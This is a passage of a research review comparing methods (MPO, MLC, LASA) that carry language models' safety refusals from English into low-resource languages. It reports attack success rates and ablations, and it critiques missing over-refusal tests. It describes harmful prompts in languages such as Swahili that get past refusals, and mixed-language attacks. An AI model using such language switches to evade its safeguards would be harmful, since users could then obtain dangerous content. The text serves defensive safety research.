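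With MPO, Llama's average ASR on AdvBench-X fell from 20.9% to 2.3%, compared with 3.5% with ORPO. On CSRT, a set of harmful prompts that mix up to ten languages in one request, it fell from 18.1% to 1.6%. MPO training included no mixed-language prompts, so some of the improvement carried over to a different kind of attack.

MPO's gains on other models were smaller. Gemma-2-9B was already fairly safe, and its MultiJail average fell from 10.95% to 6.77%, compared with 8.78% for ORPO. Qwen2.5-7B went from 37.6% to 30.3%, which is better than every standard method achieved, but it still fails on too many harmful prompts to be considered safe. Aya-101, a model built to cover many languages, improved from 36.9% to 21.2% on AdvBench-X. Scores for MPO vary between papers, and Qin and colleagues measured a fall from 21% to only 12% on the slightly older Llama-3-8B.

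MPO did little damage to the models' other abilities. The table compares each model before and after training. MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems translated by people.

| | MT-Bench, English | MT-Bench, other | MMMLU, English | MMMLU, other | MGSM, English | MGSM, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 → 7.25 | 4.81 → 4.92 | 67.7 → 67.1 | 45.4 → 44.7 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 40.1 → 44.7 |
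| Gemma-2-9B | 7.71 → 7.83 | 6.60 → 6.63 | 73.4 → 73.4 | 56.0 → 55.9 | 90.0 → 90.8 | 72.9 → 74.8 |

The one large change is Llama's gain in mathematics outside English. Most of that gain comes from Swahili, where accuracy rose from 41% to 54%. SFT and ORPO produced a similar rise, so the reward gap isn't the cause.

MPO is meant to carry English safety over to other languages, but it also lowered Llama's ASR in English. English ASR fell from 14.6% to 2.2%, even though English was the anchor and one term of the loss was meant to keep its hidden states unchanged. All five target languages also ended up with a lower ASR than English had at the start, so MPO must have done more than copy the English behaviour. One possibility is that training on 700 refusals made the model more inclined to refuse in general.

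A test of over-refusal would help to settle this, but Zhao and colleagues didn't run one. The stable MT-Bench scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but MT-Bench has few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the model might still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

### How much of the work does the English gap do?

In ablations on Llama, Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with either a fixed number for every pair or the gap from another language. The table lists both kinds of run by target size, which is the other language's average gap in the second kind.

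| Target | Size | MultiJail ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.9 | 5.17 |
| Bengali gap | 0.04 | 58.2 | – |
| Swahili gap | 0.05 | 44.5 | – |
| Constant | 0.1 | 56.9 | 4.82 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 21.2 | 5.09 |
| Arabic gap | 0.60 | 17.0 | – |
| Constant | 1.0 | 7.2 | 4.99 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.1 | 5.17 |
| English gap (MPO) | 1.58 | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| Constant | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.47 |
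| Constant | 20 | 3.4 | 4.65 |

These runs are better evidence than the original correlation that the reward gap affects safety, because they show how safety changes when the gap is changed. Training towards a tiny gap, with a constant of 0.1, made the model much less safe than no training at all, raising English ASR from 15% to 25%. Safety improved as the target rose to about 2, then levelled off.

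They are weaker evidence for using English. A constant of 1.58, the average English gap in the training set, gave a slightly lower ASR than MPO and an MT-Bench score only 0.08 points worse. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains from this constant as limited and conclude that a separate target for each pair works better, but the constant did slightly better on safety. Differences this small could easily be noise, so matching each English pair has no demonstrated safety advantage over one well-chosen number.

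The results for other anchors point the same way. Arabic, with an average gap of 0.60, performs between the constants of 0.5 and 1.0, as the size of its gap would predict. It cut the average ASR nearly in half, although Zhao and colleagues say it brought no meaningful improvement. Bengali did about as badly as a constant of 0.1. On Llama, English may therefore be a good anchor mainly because its gap is large. English at least supplies a sensible target without a search. When using a constant, the search matters because a value of 2.0 already lowers the MT-Bench score by 0.7 points.

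Qwen is strong in both English and Chinese, and its reward gaps in the two languages are almost the same, at 1.87 and 1.81. But with Chinese as the anchor, the MultiJail average fell from 37.6% to 30.3% (the main Qwen result given above), while with English it fell only to 35.6%. The size of the gap can't explain this difference, most of which came from Bengali and Swahili. Qwen was slightly safer in Chinese than in English before training, with 9 successful attacks compared with 13, but a difference of four prompts is too small to say that this was the reason.

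The anchor, the English reward gap, has to stay fixed. When Zhao and colleagues recomputed it with the model in training, Llama's average ASR rose to 65%, and its English ASR rose from 15% to 57%. If the anchor moves, training can bring the two gaps together by shrinking the English gap instead of widening the other language's. ASR rose much less for Gemma and Qwen, by one and five percentage points compared with normal MPO.

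### What the other parts contribute

The term that holds English hidden states in place makes the model more useful and slightly less safe. Without it, Llama's MultiJail average was 4.9% instead of 6.0%, but its MT-Bench average fell from 5.25 to 4.86. The English score barely changed, while the largest drops were in Japanese, from 5.26 to 4.41, and Bengali, from 4.11 to 3.46. The constraint on English prompts therefore protected the other languages more than English, perhaps because it limits how far training can change the weights they all share.

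A more common way to protect a model is a KL penalty, which keeps its output probabilities close to those of the original. With this penalty, the MT-Bench score was slightly higher, at 5.32, but ASR rose to 42%. Zhao and colleagues say the penalty leaves the model too little freedom to adapt. That would explain why a model stayed the same, but not why Llama's ASR in Swahili doubled from 38% to 76%.

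Removing length normalisation had a similar effect, with an ASR of 45% on average and 77% in Swahili. A plausible reason is that when refusals are much shorter than harmful answers, their unnormalised totals are already much higher, and differences in length between translations then shift the target for reasons unrelated to safety.

MPO works well even with poor translations. Zhao and colleagues translated the training data with three sizes of NLLB, an open translation model, from 600 million to 3.3 billion weights. MPO had the lowest ASR with all three, while the results of the standard methods varied considerably. The researchers also tried data from MAPO, a method that samples several responses in the target language and ranks them by how well they match the English one. On these data, ASR was 16.4% with DPO and 4.7% with MPO. MPO also worked well on the pairs that Llama had translated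 itself. A bad translation affects how probable the two responses are, but the target comes from the English originals, which contain no translation errors.

MPO also beat two methods that bring the hidden states of different languages closer together to improve general ability. CLA left Llama's average ASR at 30%, and LENS raised it to 50%. Neither was designed for safety, so these results are weak evidence of how well aligning hidden states for safety would work.

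### When is the anchor a sound target?

MPO assumes that the anchor's preference between safe and unsafe answers is worth copying, and that the model can express the same preference in the target language.

Some independent evidence supports using English as a source of preferences. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) compared reward models trained on English preferences with ones trained on preferences in the target language. The English-trained models scored higher on average, even when judging responses in other languages. This supports MPO only indirectly, because the study tested separate reward models and covered preferences of all kinds.

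A model's English preferences can still be wrong. If Llama slightly favours the harmful answer to some English prompt, with a gap of −0.3, MPO will train it towards the same gap on the Swahili translation. Using a fixed constant as the target instead of the English gap avoids this problem, which may be why it did so well.

Zhao and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to transfer safety rules from English because the rules are universal. This is convincing for bomb-making, but less so for harms that depend on local products, customs or politics. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined hidden states for two kinds of harmful prompt in low-resource languages: literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture. Within a language, the two kinds had closely related representations, but both were only weakly connected to the representations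 involved in English safety. This correlational evidence suggests that safety in English doesn't carry over to these prompts by itself, which is a reason to train on the target language, as MPO does. It also suggests that a test made of translated prompts can miss the culturally adapted ones.

The model must also know the target language well enough for MPO to work. Gemma writes decent Swahili, with an MT-Bench score of 6.15, and MPO cut its ASR in Swahili from 14.6% to 7.9%. Qwen can hardly follow Swahili, and its ASR only fell from 98% to 92%. Training a model to prefer one fixed refusal more strongly is of little use if it can't write a coherent refusal of its own.

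MPO tolerates bad translations, but it still needs translated prompts, refusals and harmful answers for every target language.

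## Can safety spread if translations of a prompt are represented alike?

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs translated prompts but, unlike MPO, no translated answers. Its Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) loss trains a model so that the hidden states for all translations of a prompt point in the same direction, a property called representation consistency. The model learns to refuse through ordinary safety training on English answers alone while the MLC loss is applied, and these refusals should then carry over to the other languages.

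LENS, an earlier method for aligning hidden states across languages, splits each hidden state into a part that languages share and a part specific to one language. It then moves the shared parts closer together and the specific parts further apart.

### From ten prompts to one matrix

Each training example consists of an English prompt, a safe and an unsafe answer in English, and translations of the prompt into nine other languages. MLC turns the ten versions of the prompt into a single matrix:

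1. For each version, take the hidden state $h$ of the last token of the prompt, by default at the final layer.
2. Apply a linear projection, $r = Wh + b$, whose weights train along with the model.
3. Divide $r$ by its length, which gives a unit vector $z$ that keeps only the direction.
4. Stack the ten unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z$.

A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns lie on one line through the origin, so if $Z$ has rank 1, all ten translations share a direction. Real hidden states never line up perfectly, so the loss must measure how close $Z$ is to rank 1.

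Singular values provide one. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much of the columns lies along it. The largest is $\sigma_1$, the next $\sigma_2$, and so on. If all the columns lie on one line, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. For $m$ unit vectors the squares of the singular values always add up to $m$, and the squared distance from $Z$ to the nearest rank-1 matrix is

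$$\sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2 = m - \sigma_1^2$$

Making $\sigma_1$ larger therefore brings the translations closer to a shared direction. With ten languages, $\sigma_1$ can be at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16.

Bu and colleagues treat the singular values like scores in a competition that $\sigma_1$ should win:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

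averaged over the prompts in a batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how far $\sigma_1$ must be ahead before the loss becomes small. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss of the ordinary safety training, usually DPO, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency term.

### The case of two languages

With only English and Swahili, the singular values depend only on the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two unit vectors. $c$ is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a positive $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$.

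| Cosine | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Loss at $\tau = 1$ | Loss at $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

At a temperature of 1, the loss keeps falling until the vectors coincide, where it reaches its minimum of 0.22. At 0.2, the loss is almost zero once the cosine similarity reaches 0.8, so training hardly pushes the vectors any closer, and the two languages' representations can stay somewhat different. In experiments, higher temperatures made the model safer but hurt its knowledge in other languages. Bu and colleagues recommend 0.2 as a compromise.

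Vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions would also satisfy this loss, because they lie on one line too. At $c = -1$ the singular values are again $\sqrt{2}$ and 0, and if the cosine starts negative, training pushes it towards −1. This probably didn't happen in practice. Bu and colleagues plotted the average similarity between each pair of languages on a scale from 0.2 to 1, which suggests that the averages were positive even before training. MLC made them uniformly high.

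The consistency loss also treats all languages alike, so it could move English representations toward Swahili ones instead of the reverse. MPO failed disastrously on Llama when its English reference was allowed to change during training. In MLC, the DPO term keeps training the model to refuse in English, and English safety didn't suffer.

### Safety in ten languages

Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 2,835 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on 180 others. GPT-4o translated the prompts and scored each answer's safety from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of safe answers from Qwen in seven of the ten languages and the average for all ten. DPO used only English pairs, while MPO and the distillation method SDRRL used translated answers.

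| Safe answers (%) | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Urdu | Pashto | Kurdish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.3 | 96.1 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 33.9 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 59.55 |
| SDRRL | 57.2 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 69.4 | 61.1 | 70.28 |
| MPO | 81.1 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 4.4 | 70.6 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 65.50 |
| DPO | 99.4 | 98.3 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 50.6 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 66.44 |
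| DPO + MLC | 99.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 95.94 |

English DPO barely improved safety in Swahili or Kurdish, but adding MLC raised the safety rate above 90% in every language. Gemma was already much safer. DPO alone left its average safety rate at 82%, and adding MLC raised it to 97%.

DPO is the most informative comparison because it differs from the full method only in the consistency term. MPO and SDRRL made both models less safe even in English, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that MPO made Llama safer in English. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that, on their data, the competing methods may do worse than in the original papers.

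The paper also reports pairwise agreement, which is how often two languages get the same verdict, safe or unsafe, on the same prompt. On Qwen, agreement rose from 50% before training to 54% with DPO and 97% with MLC. On Gemma, it rose to 99.9% with MLC. The MLC figures are slightly too high to be right. If one language has a safe rate of 99% and another 91%, their verdicts must differ on at least 8% of prompts. Over all pairs of languages, the published safe rates allow at most 96.7% agreement for Qwen and 98.5% for Gemma. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall result.

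The gains hold for smaller models. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, the average rose from 50% before training to 67% with DPO and 94% with MLC. On the 3-billion version, it rose from 54% to 64% with DPO and 92% with MLC, and Swahili was the weakest language under MLC at 86%.

The MultiJail test used new prompts, and five of its languages (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese) were not in the MLC training data.

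| Average ASR (%) | Qwen, trained languages | Qwen, unseen languages | Gemma, trained languages | Gemma, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.27 | 8.06 | 4.38 | 4.13 |
| MPO | 4.19 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 2.48 |
| DPO | 10.54 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| DPO + MLC | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

An ASR below 1% in languages without training prompts is impressive, but the unseen languages were a fairly easy test. Javanese is the only low-resource one, and Qwen's ASR there was only 10% before MLC. The results therefore don't show whether MLC would work in an unseen language where the model is as weak as it is in Kurdish or Pashto.

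### Are the safe answers useful?

The scores for MPO in Swahili show a problem with these measurements. Qwen trained with MPO gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% of Swahili prompts on MultiJail, but only 4.4% of its Swahili answers on the PKU-SafeRLHF test were safe. Most of its answers were probably unusable text, which MultiJail didn't count as unsafe and PKU-SafeRLHF didn't count as safe. Qin and colleagues, who count unusable text as a successful attack, measured a Swahili ASR of 99% for untrained Qwen on MultiJail, while Bu and colleagues measured 31%. Much of MLC's 87-point gain in Swahili therefore probably comes from readable answers replacing nonsense, rather than refusals replacing dangerous instructions.

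Many of these readable answers are in English. One test prompt was a Swahili question about which country "we" should bomb if we had to bomb one. Before training, Qwen named Kenya and added some garbled remarks about maize. After training, it replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it in English or another language. That reply is safe but not really a refusal, and a user who asked a harmless question in Swahili might get the same one.

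Bu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the model often answers in English when the prompt is in a low-resource language, and that it sometimes blocks a harmful request because it is unsure what the prompt means. They don't report how often either happens. Krasnodębska and colleagues argue that a multilingual safety test should measure the language of the answer as well as the ASR. Their ranking of training mixes changes when they combine the two measures.

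The choice of layer may explain the English answers. At the final layer, the hidden state of the prompt's last token determines the first token of the answer. If that state points in nearly the same direction for a Swahili prompt as for its English translation, the model will tend to start both answers with the same English word. The projection loosens this constraint by letting the original hidden states differ in ways that $W$ filters out.

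*LaCoMSA* (2026) describes a related method that guards against this problem. It rewards answers in weaker languages for having hidden states close to those of the English answers, and uses a factor at the final layer to penalise answering in the wrong language. The method is meant to improve general ability. On a model based on Llama-3-8B, it raised the win rate in a multilingual comparison of answers by up to 6.8 percentage points.

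### What happens to the model's other abilities?

Qwen's score on MMLU, the English original of the MMMLU knowledge test, hardly changed, from 76.4% before training to 76.3% after DPO with MLC. On MMMLU-lite, a sample of about 20,000 questions from the multilingual version, Qwen's score fell from 55.2% to 52.7%. DPO alone accounts for only about half a point of that drop. Gemma's score on MMMLU-lite rose from 49.3% to 54.6%, with the largest gains in languages that were not in the training data. Bu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stronger multilingual representations make it more resilient, which could explain why its score didn't fall but not why it rose by five points.

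They also tried several variants of the method on Qwen:

| Variant | Safe answers (%) | MMMLU-lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.6 | 55.2 |
| DPO + MLC | 95.9 | 52.7 |
| No projection | 98.1 | 47.4 |
| Small neural network (autoencoder) instead of the projection | 83.2 | 47.4 |
| Pairwise cosine loss | 98.1 | 45.9 |
| Prompts translated by NLLB | 96.8 | 47.8 |
| 30% of translated sentences corrupted | 96.6 | 45.8 |

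Without the projection, the loss acts directly on the hidden states. The cosine loss pushes every pair of languages towards a cosine of 1, so opposed vectors no longer satisfy the loss. Both changes constrain the model more tightly, and both made it slightly safer but considerably worse at multilingual questions. A learned projection could in principle satisfy the loss by giving the same output for every prompt, without changing the model. The run without a projection rules this out.

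The weight $\lambda$ involves a similar trade-off. Safety was highest at around 0.8, but multilingual knowledge was better at 0.2 to 0.4, where it exceeded the untrained model's. Applying the loss at a middle or late layer instead of the final one also preserved more knowledge but reduced safety somewhat.

### No test of over-refusal

The MLC paper reports no test of over-refusal, even in its appendices. As with MPO, general benchmarks such as MMMLU-lite can't replace one.

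Such a test would be useful because Bu and colleagues kept only training examples in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe, so the data contain few if any ordinary harmless requests. The consistency loss makes the representations of a prompt's translations more alike, but it has no term that keeps different prompts apart. A model could therefore satisfy both parts of the objective by representing every Kurdish prompt like a harmful English one.

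The results with corrupted translations fit this worry. Bu and colleagues truncated 30% of the sentences or inserted irrelevant characters and unrelated passages, and safety didn't fall at all. They conclude that safety is a high-level property of meaning that survives moderate noise, but the model might instead have learned to refuse without matching the meaning of each prompt. Pairing each Swahili prompt with an unrelated harmful English one during training would help decide between the two explanations. If safety rose just as much, matching meanings couldn't be the reason.

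### How much data does it save?

Prompts are much shorter than answers, so translating only the prompts requires much less text. Bu and colleagues count 0.59 million tokens for English DPO and about 1.8 million with MLC, compared with about 15 million for MPO and 64 million for LDR, a method in which a model improves itself on material translated between languages.

MPO's token count depends on the size of the data set. If it covers all 2,835 examples in ten languages, each pair of answers with its prompt averages about 530 tokens. At that length, the 700 pairs that Zhao and colleagues originally used for MPO would total less than 0.4 million tokens. MLC's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer tokens per example. Those 700 pairs came from only 100 prompts, and nobody has shown how MLC performs with so few.

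More importantly, nobody has to write or check a refusal in Pashto. Qin and colleagues point out that MLC still needs safe and unsafe answers in English, while their own method needs no ready-made answers. This is a minor drawback for most developers because English answers are easy to get.

How well MLC works also depends on the training method it is combined with. Bu and colleagues tested it with SFT, DPO, SimPO and ORPO. Safety improved in every case, especially in Swahili and Kurdish, but more with DPO and SimPO than with SFT and ORPO. The consistency loss contains no information about which answers are safe, so it can only spread what the other training teaches in English. If that training is weak, English will be poorly protected, and the other languages will at best become as safe as English.

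### A test by another team

*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared MLC with its own method on three models that accept images as well as text. The prompts were ones in which the danger comes mainly from either the image or the text, and any answer that an automatic judge didn't class as safe counted as a successful attack. The table gives the average ASR in six languages before and after MLC training.

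| ASR (%) | Dangerous image | Dangerous text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8 → 10.6 | 26.8 → 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.0 → 14.1 | 14.7 → 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7 → 17.2 | 18.4 → 10.1 |

MLC helped on all three models, usually more than the other existing methods in the comparison. But attack success rates (ASR) stayed far above the original paper's, which were below 1%, and still differed widely between languages. With dangerous images, Qwen's ASR fell to 6% in English but only to 27% in French and 25% in Japanese, two languages with plenty of training text. In four languages absent from training, its average ASR fell from 35% to 24%.

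MLC wasn't designed for what makes these tests harder than the original ones, since its loss aligns translations of text and doesn't address images separately. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. With Llama-Guard as the judge instead, the ASR after MLC was between 4% and 8% on every model. Shi and colleagues tested their own method for over-refusal but didn't report a result for MLC, so it's still unclear whether MLC causes over-refusal.

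### Does a shared representation bring shared behaviour?

MLC rests on the assumption that a model will treat two prompts alike if it represents them alike. Bu and colleagues support this with similarity measurements on 20 test prompts. English DPO hardly changed how similarly the model represented translations and hardly closed the safety gap, while MLC raised both similarity and safety. This is what the assumption predicts, but it only compares whole training runs. They didn't test whether the prompts whose translations ended up most similar also got the most consistent answers.

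The assumption is close to true for the first token of an answer, because the final hidden state determines that token. The rest of the answer also depends on the hidden states of all the earlier tokens, which the loss doesn't constrain directly. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse, so controlling the first few words may be enough for a simple harmful request. It is less clear whether this is enough against someone trying to get around the refusal.

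Other studies suggest that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that hidden states can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages even when the model doesn't refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of model internals, links failed refusals to a mismatch between how a model represents harm in a given language and the refusal direction found in English. If this is right, making the representations of translations similar will help only when it aligns the directions that refusal depends on. MLC aligns the whole projected vector without singling out those directions.

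*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) questions how well models recognise harm in these languages. When harmful prompts were compared with easy harmless ones, a measure of harmfulness carried over almost perfectly to Amharic and Swahili, scoring above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, the signal weakened in languages with less training text. MLC might strengthen the signal by giving a Swahili prompt the clearer representation of its English translation, or it might weaken the signal further by drawing harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes together. Bu and colleagues didn't measure how well their trained models distinguish the two.

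## Can safety be learned at a layer where languages share meaning?

MLC makes the representations of translations more similar at the final layer, just before the model picks the first word of its answer. Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (*LASA*; Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works in the middle of the model instead. It attaches a small harm classifier to a layer where translations of a request have similar hidden states, then trains the model to base its response on the classifier's output. The safety data are only in English, Chinese and Korean, so a model can become safer in Swahili only if something it learns from those languages carries over.

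According to Yang and colleagues, the safety gap arises because a model's representation of meaning is shared across many languages, but its refusals still depend partly on the few languages used in its safety training.

### Finding the semantic bottleneck

To choose the layer, Yang and colleagues run the same questions in several languages through the model. They group the hidden states at each layer by meaning, with all translations of a question together, and separately by language. They then use the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points fit a given grouping, to see which grouping fits better.

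For a single hidden state $x$, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette value is

$$s(x) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A value near 1 means $x$ is close to its own group and far from all others. A negative value means another group is closer to $x$ than its own. The layer's score $S$ is the average of these values over all hidden states.

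Suppose the hidden state of a Swahili question about building a bomb is on average 4 units from those of its translations and 10 units from the nearest other question's group. Its value for grouping by meaning is $(10-4)/10 = 0.6$. If it is on average 10 units from the other Swahili questions but only 8 from the nearest other language, its value for grouping by language is $(8-10)/10 = -0.2$. At this layer, the question's hidden state clusters more by meaning than by language.

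The semantic bottleneck is the layer where the difference between the two scores is largest:

$$L^s = \arg\max_l \left( S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}} \right)$$

In all the models that Yang and colleagues plotted, hidden states group mainly by language in the early layers and mainly by meaning in the middle layers. They group by language again in the late layers, as the model prepares to write in a specific language. The bottleneck is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Across seven models, it lies between 44% and 68% of the model's depth. It is layer 29 in both the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B and the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, so model size doesn't predict its position. Developers therefore have to measure it for each model, which requires translated questions but no training.

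The pattern doesn't depend on one translator, since it looked much the same when Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's translations with ones from Google Translate or NLLB. But every model has a layer where the difference is largest, even a model that represents translations quite differently at every layer, so finding a bottleneck doesn't establish that Swahili prompts lie close to English ones there.

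### Training a classifier in the middle

The harm classifier is a small neural network that adds roughly 0.2% to the model's weights. It takes the hidden state $h$ at the bottleneck and computes one number, $z$, which is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. With the language model frozen, training minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = -\left[\, s \log \sigma(z) + (1-s) \log\left(1-\sigma(z)\right) \right]$$

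where $s$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Whether this works in Swahili depends on how well the model knows Swahili. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on English, Chinese and Korean for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, then compared the classifiers' accuracy on Swahili prompts with the models' Swahili scores on MMLU, the knowledge test. A saturation curve fits the results:

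$$\text{Acc}_{\text{harm}} = c \left(1 - a\, e^{-b\, \text{Acc}_{\text{MMLU}}}\right)$$

Accuracy on harm rises quickly as a weak model improves in Swahili, then levels off towards the ceiling $c$. The curve fits very closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.988 out of 1, but it has three free constants and Yang and colleagues list only six sizes of Qwen2.5 among their models, which makes a close fit easier to get. Larger models are also better at nearly everything, so we can't tell from the curve whether accuracy rises with knowledge of Swahili or with general ability. Fits for Thai and for the newer Qwen3 models were looser, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.90.

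The curve still implies a limit. If a model doesn't understand a Swahili sentence, it can't judge whether the sentence is dangerous, and adding a classifier at a middle layer won't change that. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both average about 44% on MMLU in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, where guessing would give 25%. Yang and colleagues didn't test any language the models barely know.

### Acting on the verdict

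The last stage trains the language model to write its answer given the classifier's output. Yang and colleagues use a version of KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need preference pairs. Each answer $y$ only needs a label $w$, desirable or undesirable, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \omega(w)\, \sigma\left( \lambda \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, z)} - k \right) \right)$$

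averaged over the data. The logarithm measures how much more probable the answer has become than in the frozen copy, and the baseline $k$ allows for how far the model has moved overall. For training to favour good answers, the weight $\omega$ has to be negative for desirable answers and positive for undesirable ones.

In practice, the model receives words, not the number $z$ as the formula suggests. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system inserts a short statement before the answer, phrased as the model's own thought, that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse safely in the user's language. When the classifier does not flag the prompt, the model answers as usual.

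LASA changes the model's weights, but it also needs the classifier and the inserted text every time the model runs. This adds little computation because the classifier uses a hidden state that the model computes anyway. Needing the classifier is more of a problem for open-weight models, because someone can run the trained weights without it. The model then never receives the warning, and during training the prompts without a warning were harmless. It might therefore comply with harmful requests more often than an ordinary safety-trained model. Yang and colleagues don't report how safe the model is without the classifier.

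The last stage also changes the layers below the bottleneck but keeps the classifier fixed. Unlike MPO, LASA has no term that holds hidden states in place, so they could drift away from those the classifier was trained on. The results below suggest that they didn't drift far.

### Results in ten languages

Yang and colleagues took harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, had GPT-4o write refusals, and added general conversation data. GPT-4o also translated the English material into Chinese and Korean. They trained every competing method on the same three languages, then tested them in ten languages on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B's average ASR across both tests and all ten languages fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. In Swahili, it fell from 46% to 8% on MultiJail and from 58% to 16% on HarmBench. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

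| ASR (%) | MultiJail, Swahili | MultiJail, Bengali | MultiJail, all ten | HarmBench, Swahili | HarmBench, Bengali | HarmBench, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56 | 27 | 12.5 | 86 | 52 | 25.1 |
| KTO | 57 | 11 | 7.8 | 73 | 28 | 13.5 |
| MPO | 46 | 16 | 8.1 | 72 | 32 | 14.7 |
| ORPO | 45 | 12 | 6.4 | 56 | 14 | 7.5 |
| LASA | 13 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 16 | 5.6 |

Ordinary training in three languages barely reduced the attack success rate for Swahili on MultiJail, while LASA cut it by three quarters. That is a large effect for a language absent from the safety data, but one in four requests still succeeded on HarmBench.

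LASA's advantage over ORPO is much smaller without Swahili, and on HarmBench it reverses. Averaged over the other nine HarmBench languages, Qwen's rate is 3.4% with LASA and 2.1% with ORPO, and Llama's is 2.6% with LASA and 2.2% with ORPO (lower is better). In Bengali, LASA did slightly worse than ORPO on both models. On MultiJail, LASA keeps a small lead without Swahili.

MPO was at a disadvantage here because Zhao and colleagues designed it to train on each target language, and this version had no Swahili data. When they trained it on Swahili data, Llama's ASR in Swahili fell to 10.8% on MultiJail. LASA reached 8% without any Swahili data, although the two teams' scores are only loosely comparable.

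LASA also worked on larger models, keeping average ASR at around 4% on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. Translation quality made little difference. Llama's average ASR on MultiJail was 1.4% with training data translated by NLLB, 1.7% with GPT-4o's translations and 1.9% with Google's.

The models mostly kept their other abilities. Llama's multilingual score rose by one or two points on MMLU and by one point on MGSM, the mathematics test. Qwen's fell by nearly two points on MGSM and rose from 48.8% to 58.3% on MMLU. Yang and colleagues don't explain the large rise. English MMLU scores of exactly 65.0%, 67.5% and 70.0% suggest they used a small sample of questions, so part of the rise may be noise.

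The Swahili figures are also the least certain. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, and Yang and colleagues checked its judgments by hand on 200 of Llama's answers. GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% of the time in Swahili, which is 16 out of 20 if they checked the same number in each language. Errors at that rate probably don't explain a fall from 56% to 13%, but the true rate after training could differ noticeably from 13%.

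A safe answer doesn't always make sense. One Swahili prompt was a question about where to find instructions for printing an untraceable gun. After LASA training, Qwen replied in Swahili that "peacefully and without loss" nobody had given it instructions for handling or publishing firearms. The reply is harmless and in the user's language, whereas MLC produced many answers in English. Yang and colleagues don't report how often answers are in the right language or make sense.

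### Does the layer matter?

Yang and colleagues tried moving the classifier on Llama to each of four other layers, two near the input and two near the output. The attack success rate (ASR) rose in every case, and it rose more the further the classifier was from the bottleneck. Average ASR was 2.8% with the classifier at the bottleneck and 8.0% with it on the final layer, which was worse than the 4.4% for KTO with no classifier.

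This supports using a middle layer, but it doesn't show that silhouette scores identify the best one, because the ablation didn't test layers near the bottleneck. A classifier at layer 12 or 17 might do just as well, in which case a developer could skip the measurement and try a few middle layers.

The training method matters less than the classifier. Yang and colleagues repeated the last stage with SFT and ORPO instead of KTO. Comparing those runs with ordinary SFT and ORPO training shows how much the classifier's verdict adds. The figures are averages over both tests and all ten languages.

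| Average ASR (%) | SFT | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary training | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama, with LASA | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
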